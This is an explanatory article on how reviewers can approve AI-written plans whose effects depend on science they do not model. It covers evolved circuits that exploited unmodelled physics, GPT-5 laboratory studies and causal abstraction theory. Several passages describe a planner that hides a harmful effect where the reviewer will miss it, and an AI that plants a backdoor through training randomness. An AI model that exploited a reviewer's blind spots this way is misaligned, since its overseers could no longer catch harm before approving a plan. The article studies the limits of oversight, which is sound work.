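# Reviewing plans whose consequences depend on science the reviewer does not know

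## What does it mean for a plan to use science its reviewer does not know?

Plan review means judging a plan before anyone carries it out. For example, an ethics board reads the protocol of a drug trial before the trial starts, and a building inspector reads the drawings before construction starts. The planner works out what to do, and the reviewer predicts what would happen if the plan were carried out, then approves or rejects it. Either can be a person, a committee or a computer program.

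Reviewers judge a plan using a coarse model, a simplified description that keeps a few variables and drops the rest. A building inspector, for example, considers loads, spans and the strength of steel, and ignores the colour of the bricks. The dropped variables usually make no difference to the verdict, but when they do, a reviewer can understand every instruction in a plan and still be wrong about what it will cause. The risk grows when the planner knows chemistry, biology or physics that the reviewer's model leaves out.

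AI researchers care about this problem because several of them want to use very capable AI systems to write plans, which someone else would check before they are carried out. A milder form of this arrangement already exists. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) warns that institutions now hand over judgments in scientific research and other fields to systems they cannot fully inspect.

### Separating the planner from the reviewer

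*The Open Agency Model* (Drexler, 2023) starts from the usual picture of a dangerous AI, a single agent that makes plans internally and then acts on them. Drexler proposes dividing the work. Generative models write many different plans on request, independent critics help people choose among them, and separate systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps. Most of the plans are discarded. The model is intended for large jobs, such as building a factory or developing a drug. Drexler's later *Framework for a Hypercapable World* points out that human institutions already run big projects this way, through delegation, accountability and review.

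One attraction is that the plan has to exist outside the planner, in a form other systems can act on. Drexler adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. But a system can act on a plan without being able to foresee its results, just as a coppersmith can bend tubes to a drawing without knowing what they are for.

Other versions of the proposal deal with the gap in knowledge differently. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad (2022) would have the AI plan using an explicit model of the world that people also understand. This depends on what davidad calls the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, which holds that such a model can be accurate enough about the dynamics that matter while a group of humans understands it as well as they understand existing science. (davidad has since marked the draft as largely outdated by a later programme, Safeguarded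 AI.) Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI", as *AI and World Models* (2026) describes it, makes the reviewer a machine. It takes no actions itself, but forms theories from evidence and estimates what another AI's recommended actions would do, spreading probability over many theories to avoid relying on only one. Such a reviewer might know as much science as the planner. Drexler also allows for this, remarking that systems can divide the labour and still be equally competent.

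Some reviews fail for reasons unrelated to science. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level command, and that a system that asks permission after an irreversible step has only notified its user. Better design can fix both problems by showing the reviewer everything and asking before acting. A harder problem remains when the reviewer sees the whole plan in time but does not know the science that determines its consequences.

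### The air conditioner

Someone in the tenth century who wanted a cooler house would understand a plan to build it somewhere colder or to run a stream through it, and might well think of either themselves. But if they were given the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they would not see why it would cool the house, because it relies on science they don't know.

In the machine, an electric motor drives a compressor, which heats a gas by squeezing it. The hot gas releases heat through an outdoor coil and condenses. The liquid then passes through a narrow valve into a region of low pressure, where it evaporates and turns very cold, and a fan blows the room's air across the cold pipes. The blueprint shows all these parts but doesn't explain why they work. To expect cold air, the observer would need to know how pressure relates to temperature and that electricity can drive a motor. An observer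 who didn't know those facts would see only a loop of sealed pipe with a fan beside it, and would have no reason to build it even if they had come up with the same drawing by chance.

Writers on AI alignment use the example to define strong uncontainability. An agent is strongly uncontainable to an observer if it can form strategies that work through causes the observer cannot currently model. Even if told the exact strategy, the observer would not expect it to work without learning more facts. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes such an agent as winning with options that people could not have invented and would not understand if shown them in advance.

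Whether an agent is strongly uncontainable depends on the domain as well as the observer. No agent is strongly uncontainable at tic-tac-toe, because a person can play it perfectly. It is disputed whether an agent could be strongly uncontainable in the physical world. The unexplored richness of that domain makes this more plausible, though well-tested natural law is evidence against it.

Strong uncontainability is also different from being hard to predict. Nobody could predict the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer; as Arbital observes, anyone who could would be able to play chess at least as well as the machine. But a spectator who knows the rules can still recognise checkmate, whereas the tenth-century observer cannot recognise the air conditioner as a solution. Even a program that is less competent than people overall can surprise them by searching where they find it hard to look.

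The example can mislead because its observer expects too little of the machine and would reject something useful. For a reviewer whose job is to prevent harm, approving something harmful is the more serious mistake. The same ignorance can cause it, since an observer who cannot see why the pipes would cool the room also cannot predict what happens if the fluid leaks.

### What a coarse model erases

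In a more everyday example, a woman checks a diet plan that a nutrition service has written for her father, who takes a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Her model has two variables, sugar and salt, so two breakfasts with equal amounts of both are the same in her model.

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that one state of a small, simplified world corresponds to a set of states of the larger one. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2013) builds a formal theory on this idea. It uses richer and poorer vocabularies to describe the world, and a map called a projection turns each richer description into a poorer one by removing whatever the poorer vocabulary cannot express.

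Let ω be a full description of the situation under a given plan, r(ω) its coarse version, and h(ω) the resulting harm. The reviewer sees only r(ω), so she must make the same forecast for every ω with that coarse version. Her forecast can be exactly right for all of them if h is also the same for all of them, however much detail r omits, but not if h varies among them. A missing variable is a quantity that affects the outcome but is not in her model, so a harmless ω and a harmful one can differ in it and still have the same r(ω). An unmodelled effect is a real effect that her model does not represent, and the mechanism is the chain of causes from plan to result.

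Missing a variable is a different condition from being unsure about it. Schipper defines unawareness as a "lack of conception rather than the lack of information". Write K(E) for "she knows that E". She is unaware of E when she does not know E and also does not know that she does not know it:

U(E) = ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E)

In this theory, a person who is unaware of E is also unaware of its negation, and her bets would show this. Someone who is certain that E is false does not care what a bet pays if E is true, but cares a great deal what it pays if E is false. An unaware person responds to neither payoff. She therefore cannot be cautious by giving an unlikely danger a small probability, because giving E one per cent means giving its negation ninety-nine per cent, and she assigns a probability to neither.

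The theory also implies that nobody can know that they are unaware of a particular event. The daughter may suspect that her list of variables is incomplete (there is a separate literature on awareness of one's own unawareness), but that suspicion doesn't help her decide which item on the menu to question.

A reviewer's approval covers more than her model does. Schipper gives the example of an investor who buys a firm and takes on every liability in the fine print, including any the investor never conceived of. Similarly, a reviewer who approves a breakfast approves all of its chemistry.

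### Three gaps in the reviewer's knowledge

The diet plan can go wrong in three ways that call for different remedies.

- (a) The variable is in the reviewer's model with a wrong value. The daughter believes that a glass of orange juice holds ten grams of sugar, and it holds about twenty.
- (b) Science knows the variable and this reviewer does not. The plan includes grapefruit juice every morning. Grapefruit blocks an enzyme in the gut that breaks down some statins, so more of the drug reaches the blood and the risk of muscle damage goes up. A pharmacist would know this.
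- (c) Only the planner knows the variable. The nutrition service has found in its own client records that a certain seed, eaten on an empty stomach, makes people on statins faint. It has published nothing, so no pharmacist could give a warning.

Wrong values are a common problem in forecasting. The daughter can guard against one by reading the label, or by asking whether her verdict would change if her figure were off by half. Neither precaution helps with the grapefruit, because she has no figure to vary.

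The reviewer could easily solve the grapefruit problem by calling a pharmacist, but she won't think to ask about juice if she sees no connection between juice and pills. If she routinely showed the whole plan to a pharmacist, the pharmacist would catch the problem even if she never suspected it. How serious this kind of gap is therefore depends on whom the reviewer routinely consults.

Consultation fails in the seed case because only the service has the knowledge. The daughter can learn it only from the service or by watching what happens to her father. Consultation also fails in the air conditioner case, because no scholar in the tenth century knew the relevant science.

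### What the planner knows about its own plan

The situation depends on the planner's state of mind, if it has one, as well as on the reviewer's ignorance. The same written plan can come from planners with different states of mind.

In the grapefruit juice example, the service might know about the enzyme and keep quiet because it has a contract with a juice company. Its dietitian might know about the enzyme but not mention it, either because dietitians take it for granted or because the form had no box for it. Or the menu might come from a program that picks whatever past clients rated highest and has no representation of enzymes. In each case, the father drinks the same juice and the same amount of extra drug reaches his blood. The daughter's model also makes the same forecast, because nothing in it depends on what the planner knew.

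The three cases differ in how she can discover the effect. The dietitian who left the enzyme out will mention it if anyone asks a loosely related question. The service with the contract has a reason to answer badly. It also has a reason to look for what she doesn't know and put the profitable ingredient where she would miss its effect, so the effect no longer escapes her only by chance. The program has no knowledge of the effect to disclose. A complete and honest account of its reasoning would be a list of client ratings, so she would have to find the effect by testing the menu or asking someone other than the planner.

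An automatic search can also rely on an effect that no one has described, as has happened with circuits evolved on a chip. Such cases don't quite fit (c), "only the planner knows", because the planner doesn't know about the effect either. They are just as bad for the reviewer, and worse in one way, because the reviewer can't learn about the effect by asking the planner.

### Two opposed intuitions

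People who come to this problem tend to start from one of two convictions.

The optimistic view is that checking is easier than inventing. Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, written while Leike worked at OpenAI, calls this a very general principle. For example, comparing two smartphones is far easier than building a better one, and a football crowd can tell who is winning without being able to play. Leike's best numbers come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where a paper takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and about twelve in total to review, yet separate committees agree on acceptance 77% of the time. This is decent evidence that reviewers can pick up a real signal of quality in far less time than writing takes. It is weaker evidence that they would notice a missing variable, because two committees with the same gap in their knowledge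 will overlook the same flaw and agree.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues for the pessimistic view that nobody can check what they cannot represent. It considers plans drastic enough to prevent an AI catastrophe. If people cannot already carry out such a plan, it must rely on something the AI has worked out and they have not, even if that is only the fact that the plan's actions would prevent the catastrophe. People therefore cannot use their own knowledge to work out all of their effects. *AGI Ruin* also uses the air conditioner example, but sets it in the thirteenth century.

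Yudkowsky's argument conflates two reasons why a plan might be beyond us. The plan might require a longer search through known facts than any human could do, as a deep chess combination does, or it might depend on a variable that humans don't know about. Only the second kind of plan is like his air conditioner. The argument also includes a step from the claim that humans cannot trace all of a plan's consequences to the stronger claim that they cannot tell whether those consequences are acceptable.

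Leike's examples have the opposite weakness, because the evaluator already knows which variables matter. A smartphone buyer, for instance, can hold the phone and time the battery. Leike acknowledges that buyers of nutritional supplements mostly cannot test them, since that takes laboratory equipment, and that the market is often full of bad products. An AI could also hide a backdoor in another model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and an evaluator who did not know this was possible would approve the code.

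Wentworth (2022), in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, argues against the principle that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Writing a computer program that halts is trivial, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Wentworth argues that checking seems easier because people have selected problems whose answers are easy to check. A commenter replies that reviewers can reject any program that does not obviously halt and ask for another. Wentworth answers that reviewing papers or catching fraud looks easy only because nobody expects the reviewer to catch everything. The commenter then retreats to the narrower claim that a flaw that is very hard to find is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out.

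That is plausible for software, where a sceptic can run the attack and watch it succeed. The tenth-century observer would have to either learn the physics of gases or switch the machine on, which would settle the matter in minutes if there were a power supply. Leike lists as an open question how much of the advantage of checking remains when the reviewer has to decide before anyone is allowed to try the plan.

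## Do automated searches exploit effects that nobody modelled?

Yes, and there have been good examples in electronics since the 1990s. In the earliest cases, the planner was a simple search program with no physics built into it. It tried circuits on real hardware and kept whatever scored well.

### A circuit without a clock

Engineers who design digital chips use a coarse model in which every wire carries either a 0 or a 1, and one part of the chip affects another only if a wire connects them. In a real chip, transistor voltages vary continuously, and neighbouring parts can disturb each other through the shared power supply or electromagnetic fields. Designers follow strict rules to keep these effects from mattering. In 1996, Adrian Thompson reported what a search did without these rules in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*.

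The hardware was a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire by loading new settings. Thompson used a corner of the chip measuring 10 cells by 10. Each cell applies a simple logical function to signals from its neighbours. Its function and connections are set by 18 bits, so a string of 1,800 bits describes a whole circuit. No string could damage the chip, so the search could try any of them.

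The circuit had to distinguish two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by holding its output at five volts for one and zero for the other. This would be trivial with a clock or a few external timing components, but Thompson allowed neither. A cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, so the cells had to measure intervals around a hundred thousand times longer than their own reaction time, which many people thought was impossible.

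Thompson used a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. It began with 50 random strings. A desktop computer loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second tones in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the two frequencies. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. To make the other 49, the program recombined strings, favouring high scorers, and flipped two or three bits in each at random. Five thousand generations took two to three weeks.

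None of the original 50 circuits showed any ability at the task. After 220 generations, the best one did little more than copy its input to its output. By generation 2,550, the oscilloscope showed waveforms that, Thompson writes, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and from then on the output switched cleanly between five volts and zero.

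Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit depended on. Tracing every wired path that could reach the output ruled out about half of them. A program then picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and measured the circuit again. If performance dropped, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the output fixed and picked another cell. About a third of the cells turned out to matter, including some that the tracing had ruled out because they had no wired path to the output. One of these had an output connected to nothing, yet fixing it severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected an influence through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring cells, but did not establish which.

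A reviewer who read the 1,800 bits as a logic diagram could understand the function of every cell and would still conclude that the unconnected ones were idle. Deleting them to tidy up the design would break it. Engineers already know about the physics involved, which is coupling, and deliberately leave it out of their digital model. Neither the reviewer's model nor the search program described it.

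The circuit also depended on its surroundings. During the search the chip was at about 31°C, give or take five degrees. When Thompson warmed it to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output for one of the tones began to flicker. This makes sense because the circuit could only measure time through the delays in its own components, which change with temperature. When moved to a different region of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

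The dependence on one patch of silicon was real but fairly easy to repair. Thompson planned to avoid it by scoring every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The plan was not certain to work, because no test could cover every combination of conditions.

### The evolved radio

Later experiments went further outside the designers' model. Paul Layzell built a board on which software-controlled switches could connect components in almost any arrangement. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe a genetic algorithm's search for an oscillator on this board. The target was a steady 25 kHz signal from ten transistors, without the capacitors that normally set the timing. Ten of 20 runs succeeded, coming within 1% of the target frequency.

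The researchers struggled to work out how the successful circuits kept time. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. The researchers then simulated the circuits with all the parasitic capacitance (the small, unintended capacitance present in any wiring) they expected, but the simulated circuits did not oscillate. The programmable switches almost certainly played a part, but nobody could probe the circuitry inside them.

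Other runs produced circuits that scored highly without oscillating properly. A random network of transistors hardly ever oscillates, so Layzell had to reward any strong output, even noise, to get the search started. Some circuits could therefore score well by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, which were stable enough during the two milliseconds of each measurement. The tracks on the printed circuit board served as an aerial. Many of the circuits that did not oscillate were so sensitive that they responded when someone brought a hand near them.

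Some working oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They seemed to depend on tiny disturbances in the mains supply that got through extensive filtering. Reloading a circuit onto the board made it work again with the iron on or off, but only if the software set the switches in the original order. This suggests that the circuit also needed electrical charge left over from being set up.

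In earlier experiments, circuits worked only while the oscilloscope that measured them was plugged in, because current was leaking to ground through it. A simulation reproduced this behaviour once the researchers represented the oscilloscope as a resistor. Simulation could therefore handle the effect, as long as someone knew to include the oscilloscope.

Bird and Layzell conclude from this that whoever writes a simulation must specify in advance every way the environment can act on the device, and must leave most of the environment out to keep the computation manageable. A simulated search could not have produced a radio unless someone had first programmed in radio waves. They know of only one earlier machine that constructed a new sense for itself. Gordon Pask built it in 1958, using iron threads that grew through a chemical solution. He rewarded useful growth with more current, and in about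 half a day the threads could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

### Searches that run inside a simulator

The circuits could use coupling and radio waves because both were present in the room. A search that tests its candidates only in a simulator never encounters effects the simulator omits. It can still exploit the simulator's errors and find consequences of known physics that experts have missed.

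Gravitational-wave detectors, such as LIGO in the United States, use laser beams in arms several kilometres long to measure distortions of space smaller than a proton. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, described a large adjustable grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters, then let an optimiser vary hundreds of settings in a standard physics simulator. The search used roughly 1.5 million hours of processor time and found 50 designs that outperformed LIGO Voyager, a planned next-generation detector, even after the researchers tuned Voyager's own settings for comparison. The best designs improved sensitivity about twofold to fivefold, depending on the frequencies of interest.

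The simulator computed sensitivity at 100 separate frequencies. When Krenn and colleagues used fewer, the search produced designs with extremely narrow resonances at exactly the frequencies being scored. Such a detector would get an excellent score but be of little use at the frequencies in between. They also found unacceptable thermal noise in some of the simplified designs, which contained very short cavities with light mirrors. The main search had not counted this noise, so it did not penalise short cavities. They repeated the optimisation with a minimum length of five metres instead of ten centimetres to show that the noise could be reduced. Every detector physicist knows about thermal noise, and the researchers checked for it before anyone built anything.

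The designs still surprised the team. Rana Adhikari, who had led the optimisation of LIGO's detectors, says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that a student who proposed such a thing would have heard "No, no, that's ridiculous". The strange part was an extra three-kilometre ring that circulates the light before it reaches the sensor. The team took months to understand it, and concluded that it probably used a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian theorists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive if it had used the idea from the start.

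Krenn's group had a similar experience when its software proposed a way to entangle particles of light that have never met. The setup was unlike the standard one from the 1990s, and Krenn "was convinced that it must be wrong". A separate mathematical analysis showed that it would work, and in December 2024 a team in China reported that it had built the setup and that it worked.

An expert's first reaction would have led to rejection in both cases. Unlike the tenth-century observer with the air conditioner, though, the experts could confirm that a design performed well without yet knowing why, because they trusted the physics in the simulator. They had difficulty because the search had covered far more combinations than people had.

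This kind of design has spread since. The University of Vienna's September 2026 notice about a review in *Nature*, *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*, reports that AI can now propose experiments more precise than human designs in several areas of physics. The simulators still leave details out. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) models each instrument only at a "macro level of detail". *GRACE* (Hill and Ryoo, 2026) presents an agent that designs particle detectors by trying ideas in approximate models that take little compute, and moves to a full simulation only when the budget justifies it. Among the examples in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026), AI agents set up a magnetic-resonance spectrometer on live hardware and produced a sequence of control pulses that, in simulation, works more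 than ten times better than its predecessor. The spectrometer setup has been exposed to real laboratory conditions, while the pulses have been tested only against the effects somebody programmed.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects surprising results from AI systems. In most of its anecdotes, the surprise was a problem that researchers had to fix before rerunning the experiment. Its examples of real discovery depended on strong checks, such as physical experiments or automatic verification.

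### Language models with a laboratory

Since 2025, large language models have been able to run the kind of search that Thompson ran, proposing candidates and learning from physical tests. Unlike a genetic algorithm, they have already been trained on a great deal of published science when the search begins.

The first of two OpenAI studies, *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), concerned molecular cloning, the routine job of joining pieces of DNA and getting bacteria to copy the result. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard procedure, scientists at the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio carried them out, and the best results went back to the model. The joining step had five rounds of 8 to 10 proposals each, and the step that gets DNA into the bacteria had a single round of 13. The prompts stayed fixed, and people gave the model no scientific guidance.

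From the same amount of DNA, the final procedure yielded 79 times as many verified clones as the original. Most of the gain came from handling the bacteria in a simple way that specialists generally avoid because they consider the cells fragile, but the cells tolerated it well. The more inventive change was to the joining step, where GPT-5 added two proteins that, to OpenAI's knowledge, nobody had used together in a laboratory method. Together they made the reaction 2.6 times better than the original, but either one alone made it worse, so a reviewer who tested them one at a time would have rejected both.

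Nikolai Eroshenko, Red Queen Bio's chief scientist, had not been sure beforehand whether the model would do more than draw on published research. Afterwards he said, in Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work*, that the result "went meaningfully beyond that". Miles Wang of OpenAI was more cautious, calling it a novel improvement but not a foundational breakthrough. Both descriptions fit, because biochemists had already studied how the two proteins interact and a patent had mentioned a related combination in passing, but using them for this purpose was new. When the scientists retested the eight best joining reactions from all five rounds, many showed smaller effects than in the initial screen, as often happens when top scorers are picked from noisy measurements.

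The second study was much larger. Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a mixture of cell extracts and chemicals instead of living cells, and its cost depends on dozens of interacting ingredients. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the company Ginkgo Bioworks. The model designed plates of experiments, software rejected any that the robots could not carry out, and the measurements went back to the model for the next round. Over six months and six rounds, the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures. The cheapest produced a standard test protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the previous record, and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

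It is hard to say how much of that was GPT-5's doing. Before it had seen the paper that set the previous record, the model proposed replacing some expensive ingredients with cheaper precursors, the same substitution that had been central to the record. That is fairly good evidence of chemical reasoning, because the model could not have copied it from that paper. The biggest jump in performance came in the fourth round, when the team gave the model the paper, internet access and data-analysis tools. At about the same time, the team improved two of the main biological materials, so no one can now separate these causes. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Michael Jewett, whose group held the record, called the new recipe "broadly similar" to its own. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, told Buntz that the team did not know at the outset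 whether the model could design a working reaction.

Like Thompson's circuit, the recipes depended on where they were tested. Small wells on a plate get less oxygen than test tubes, and most mixtures make far less protein there. The recipe with the lowest cost in tubes yielded 3.04 grams per litre in a tube but only 0.29 in a small well. Another recipe matched it in tubes and reached 0.72 in the well, nearly three times what the previous record recipe produced there. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists this tolerance of low oxygen as a main finding. It also cautions that the record applies to a single protein. When the team tried one of the recipes on twelve others, it made enough of six to show up on a standard gel.

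In the first three rounds of the Ginkgo study, a second language model playing the role of a senior scientist criticised and scored each proposed plate before the robots ran anything. The model had wide knowledge of biochemistry, but its scores had no obvious relation to the results. The best mixtures came from plates with high and low scores alike, and costs kept falling in two later rounds when the team chose plates without any scoring. The evidence is weak, since the scores also helped decide which plates the laboratory ran, and Smith and colleagues do not claim to have settled the matter.

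Other laboratories reported similar systems later in 2026. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes one at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that studies brewer's yeast and chooses the biological questions as well as the experiments, whereas people chose the question at Ginkgo. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), in Chinese, reports a false result at Google's robotic laboratory. While screening molecules, the system identified one as an improvement, but control experiments it added later showed that the molecule did not recognise its target. The system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round.

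Testing on real matter therefore lets a search use effects that nobody modelled, but the search responds only to what the instruments measure. As *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes in its survey of such laboratories, "an unmeasured failure mode is invisible" however autonomous the platform. If one of Ginkgo's mixtures had slowly given off something toxic, the sensors would still have measured a good yield of fluorescent protein.

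### Where could a planner get science that its reviewer lacks?

Thompson's program used an effect that it had no model of. A planner that does know science its reviewer lacks must have learned it from the literature, worked it out by computation, or discovered it by experiment. People disagree about how much a planner can learn in each of these ways, and the answer affects what a reviewer should worry about.

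The literature is the least controversial source. No human has read all of it, and a model that has read much of it can connect results from fields whose specialists never talk to each other. The cloning study is one example. In another, from *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), specialists gave GPT-5 Pro their own laboratory data on immune cells. It proposed explanations they had missed "despite our deep expertise of this field", and follow-up experiments that held up in the lab. A reviewer is in a relatively good position when the science comes from the literature, because some human expert could recognise it.

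People disagree more about whether a sufficiently intelligent planner could calculate what any molecule or machine would do without a laboratory. The basic laws governing ordinary matter are well known, but the objection is that applying them this way would take far too much computation. Storing the exact quantum state of N electrons on a grid with K points in each direction takes about K^(3N) numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them, so even a crude grid with ten points in each direction would take 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

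Physicists use approximations instead, but these also have limits. The computing time for a popular method for crystals grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so a calculation that takes a minute for 100 electrons would take about two years for 10,000. The method can also be wrong by a factor of two about the band gap, a basic property that determines the colour of an LED. The computing time for a more accurate method grows with the fourth power. If a calculation with this method takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons, it would take around 19,000 years for 10,000, and the band gap would still be off by several per cent for some simple crystals.

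The planner also needs to know the particular object, and better mathematics would not remove that obstacle. The band gap of a lump of silicon depends on its impurities and temperature, which no equation supplies. Layzell's oscillators posed the same problem on a small scale, because the researchers knew the laws of electricity but not what was going on inside the switches.

This argument is strong against exact calculation, but a planner rarely needs exactness. It can use rough calculations to discard most candidates and then test the rest. It can also learn shortcuts from data. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins by learning from many shapes that experimenters had already measured, rather than by solving the equations of quantum mechanics, so even this success of computation depends on decades of laboratory work. A neural network trained to imitate a simulator, as in *Neural surrogates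 for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025), can reduce the computation a search needs, but it will also miss any effects the simulator leaves out.

Krenn and colleagues write that large-scale computer search should succeed when the space of designs is enormous, the simulator is reliable and reasonably fast, and the objective is clear. Optics meets all three conditions. Much of biology has no such simulator. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts biomedical tests, which are slow and expensive and give only partial information, with mathematics, where a program can check a candidate answer at almost no cost.

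The results of 2026 mostly fit this picture. In optics, where the simulators are good, computation alone has given experts ideas they had missed. In protein synthesis, GPT-5 anticipated an important substitution from what it had learned in training, but the record required tens of thousands of physical tests. Shetty doubts that wet-lab experiments will ever become unnecessary, although Shetty acknowledges that scientists disagree about this. None of these systems has found new fundamental physics, and *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) treats the first paradigm-shifting discovery by an AI in that field as still to come.

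If experiments remain necessary, a planner will find it harder to acquire unknown science in secret, because it has to order materials and book equipment, and each failed trial may attract attention. The need for experiments also counts against scenarios in which an AI works out an entirely new technology without testing it and gets it right the first time. It is less reassuring about ordinary use, because the Ginkgo experiments were authorised, and a robotic laboratory makes thousands of trials routine.

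Watching the experiments also doesn't guarantee understanding them. Ginkgo's scientists had every measurement that GPT-5 had. When they asked the model why its best mixtures worked, it offered several explanations, including that a cheap buffer keeps changes in acidity from ruining the yield. Smith and colleagues found these explanations plausible but said they still needed testing, even though the mixtures had already set the record.

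## Why does a missing variable matter more when plans are selected?

People usually test a coarse model on plans that nobody chose for their effect on the variables the model omits. But a planner searches for the best plan, and if an unmodelled effect makes some plans look better, the search will tend to find them, even if they are very rare. The model can therefore be wrong about the plan that reaches the reviewer even if it is right about almost every possible plan.

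### When is a coarse model a sound summary?

Researchers once thought total cholesterol in the blood was an important cause of heart disease, and tested this by putting patients on diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that higher cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) explains the conflict: total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. According to the consensus the paper cites, LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it, so two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on that risk.

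They use this example to motivate a test for coarse models. It starts with a detailed causal model, which lists variables and how each depends on the others, and a list of allowed actions, each of which sets some of the variables to chosen values. A function τ translates detailed states into coarse ones, and a function ω translates detailed actions into coarse actions. There are then two ways to forecast the coarse result of an action i. One is to work out its effect in the detailed model and translate the result. The other is to translate the action first and work out its effect in the coarse model. The coarse model passes if both routes give the same probabilities:

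τ(P_detailed after i) = P_coarse after ω(i), for every allowed action i

Temperature and pressure pass this test for heating a gas, because an engineer gets the same answer with or without tracking the molecules. Total cholesterol fails it because both diets count as the same coarse action, "raise the total", and no single forecast for that action fits both results.

A coarse model can pass the test while leaving out a variable that affects the outcome. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, in a model without causal loops, dropping a variable that no allowed action directly changes leaves the forecasts for the remaining variables exactly right. The dropped variable becomes part of the background noise.

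This applies to the daughter checking her father's diet plan. Suppose the enzyme that breaks down his statin is weak in one person in a hundred, half of those people get muscle damage, and nobody else does. A model without the enzyme gives everyone a risk of 0.5%. As long as no menu affects the enzyme, that figure is correct for every menu, and more data will only confirm it. Then the nutrition service adds grapefruit juice, which blocks the enzyme. If a blocked enzyme is as bad as a weak one, the risk is now 50%, but the model still gives 0.5%. The old data don't show the higher risk because nobody in them drank the juice.

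Rubenstein and colleagues point out that each of their exact results would fail if its list of allowed actions were longer. This seriously limits the results' use in plan review, because a creative planner is useful largely because it proposes actions that nobody has tried.

### Actions with no counterpart

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) tightens the test by deriving ω, the translation of actions, from τ, the translation of states, so nobody can pick a convenient ω by hand. A detailed action then matches a coarse one if the states possible after the detailed action translate into exactly the states possible after the coarse one.

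One of their examples is an object in the earth's gravity. The detailed model has its velocity v, height h and mass m. The coarse model has only its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. If someone sets the mass to a particular value, velocity and height are still free, so every pair of energies is still possible, and the rule translates "set the mass" as "do nothing". But setting the mass changes the energies. If v and h are both 1, the energies are 0.5m and 9.81m, so the coarse model would need a different forecast for "do nothing" at every value of m, which no model can give.

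The missing variable is mass, and in the coarse model a plan that changes mass looks like a plan that changes nothing. Beckers and Halpern keep the coarse model usable by excluding actions that set the mass alone. An analyst who knows about mass can exclude those actions, but a reviewer who has never thought of mass wouldn't know what to exclude.

In another of their examples, 99 voters fall into three groups, and a campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. The coarse model keeps each group's total vote and the winner. It works if the advertisements are the only allowed actions, but nothing in it clearly corresponds to an action that changes one particular person's vote, such as a bribe.

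A good fit to the past is also weaker evidence for a model when the past contains few kinds of action. Beckers and Halpern construct two unrelated models that each pass the original test as a summary of the other, because the only allowed action is to do nothing and only one background situation ever occurs. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a coarse model that passes even though it lacks a causal link present in another coarse model of the same system.

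### Average error and worst error

Most useful coarse models are only approximately right, so someone has to decide how to measure their errors. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) discusses setting a room to 70°F. This normally means warming the air fairly evenly, but one could reach the same average by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. Nobody considers this when adjusting a thermostat, because heaters have fans that mix the air.

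Let y be a coarse action such as "set the room to 70°F", let x be one of the detailed ways to carry it out, and let d(x) be the gap between the coarse forecast and what x really leads to. Beckers and colleagues define one measure using the worst case and another using an average over the usual ways of carrying out the action. Leaving aside the variation in background conditions, these are:

worst error = max d(x)

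average error = Σ P(x | y) d(x)

The average error is the sensible measure for an ordinary heater, but it depends on P(x | y), which describes how people usually carry out the action. A planner that compares many versions of x and submits the one it ranks highest replaces that distribution with its own. If it always picks the same version, the average error becomes the error for that version, which can be as large as the worst case.

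### Ten plans in ten thousand

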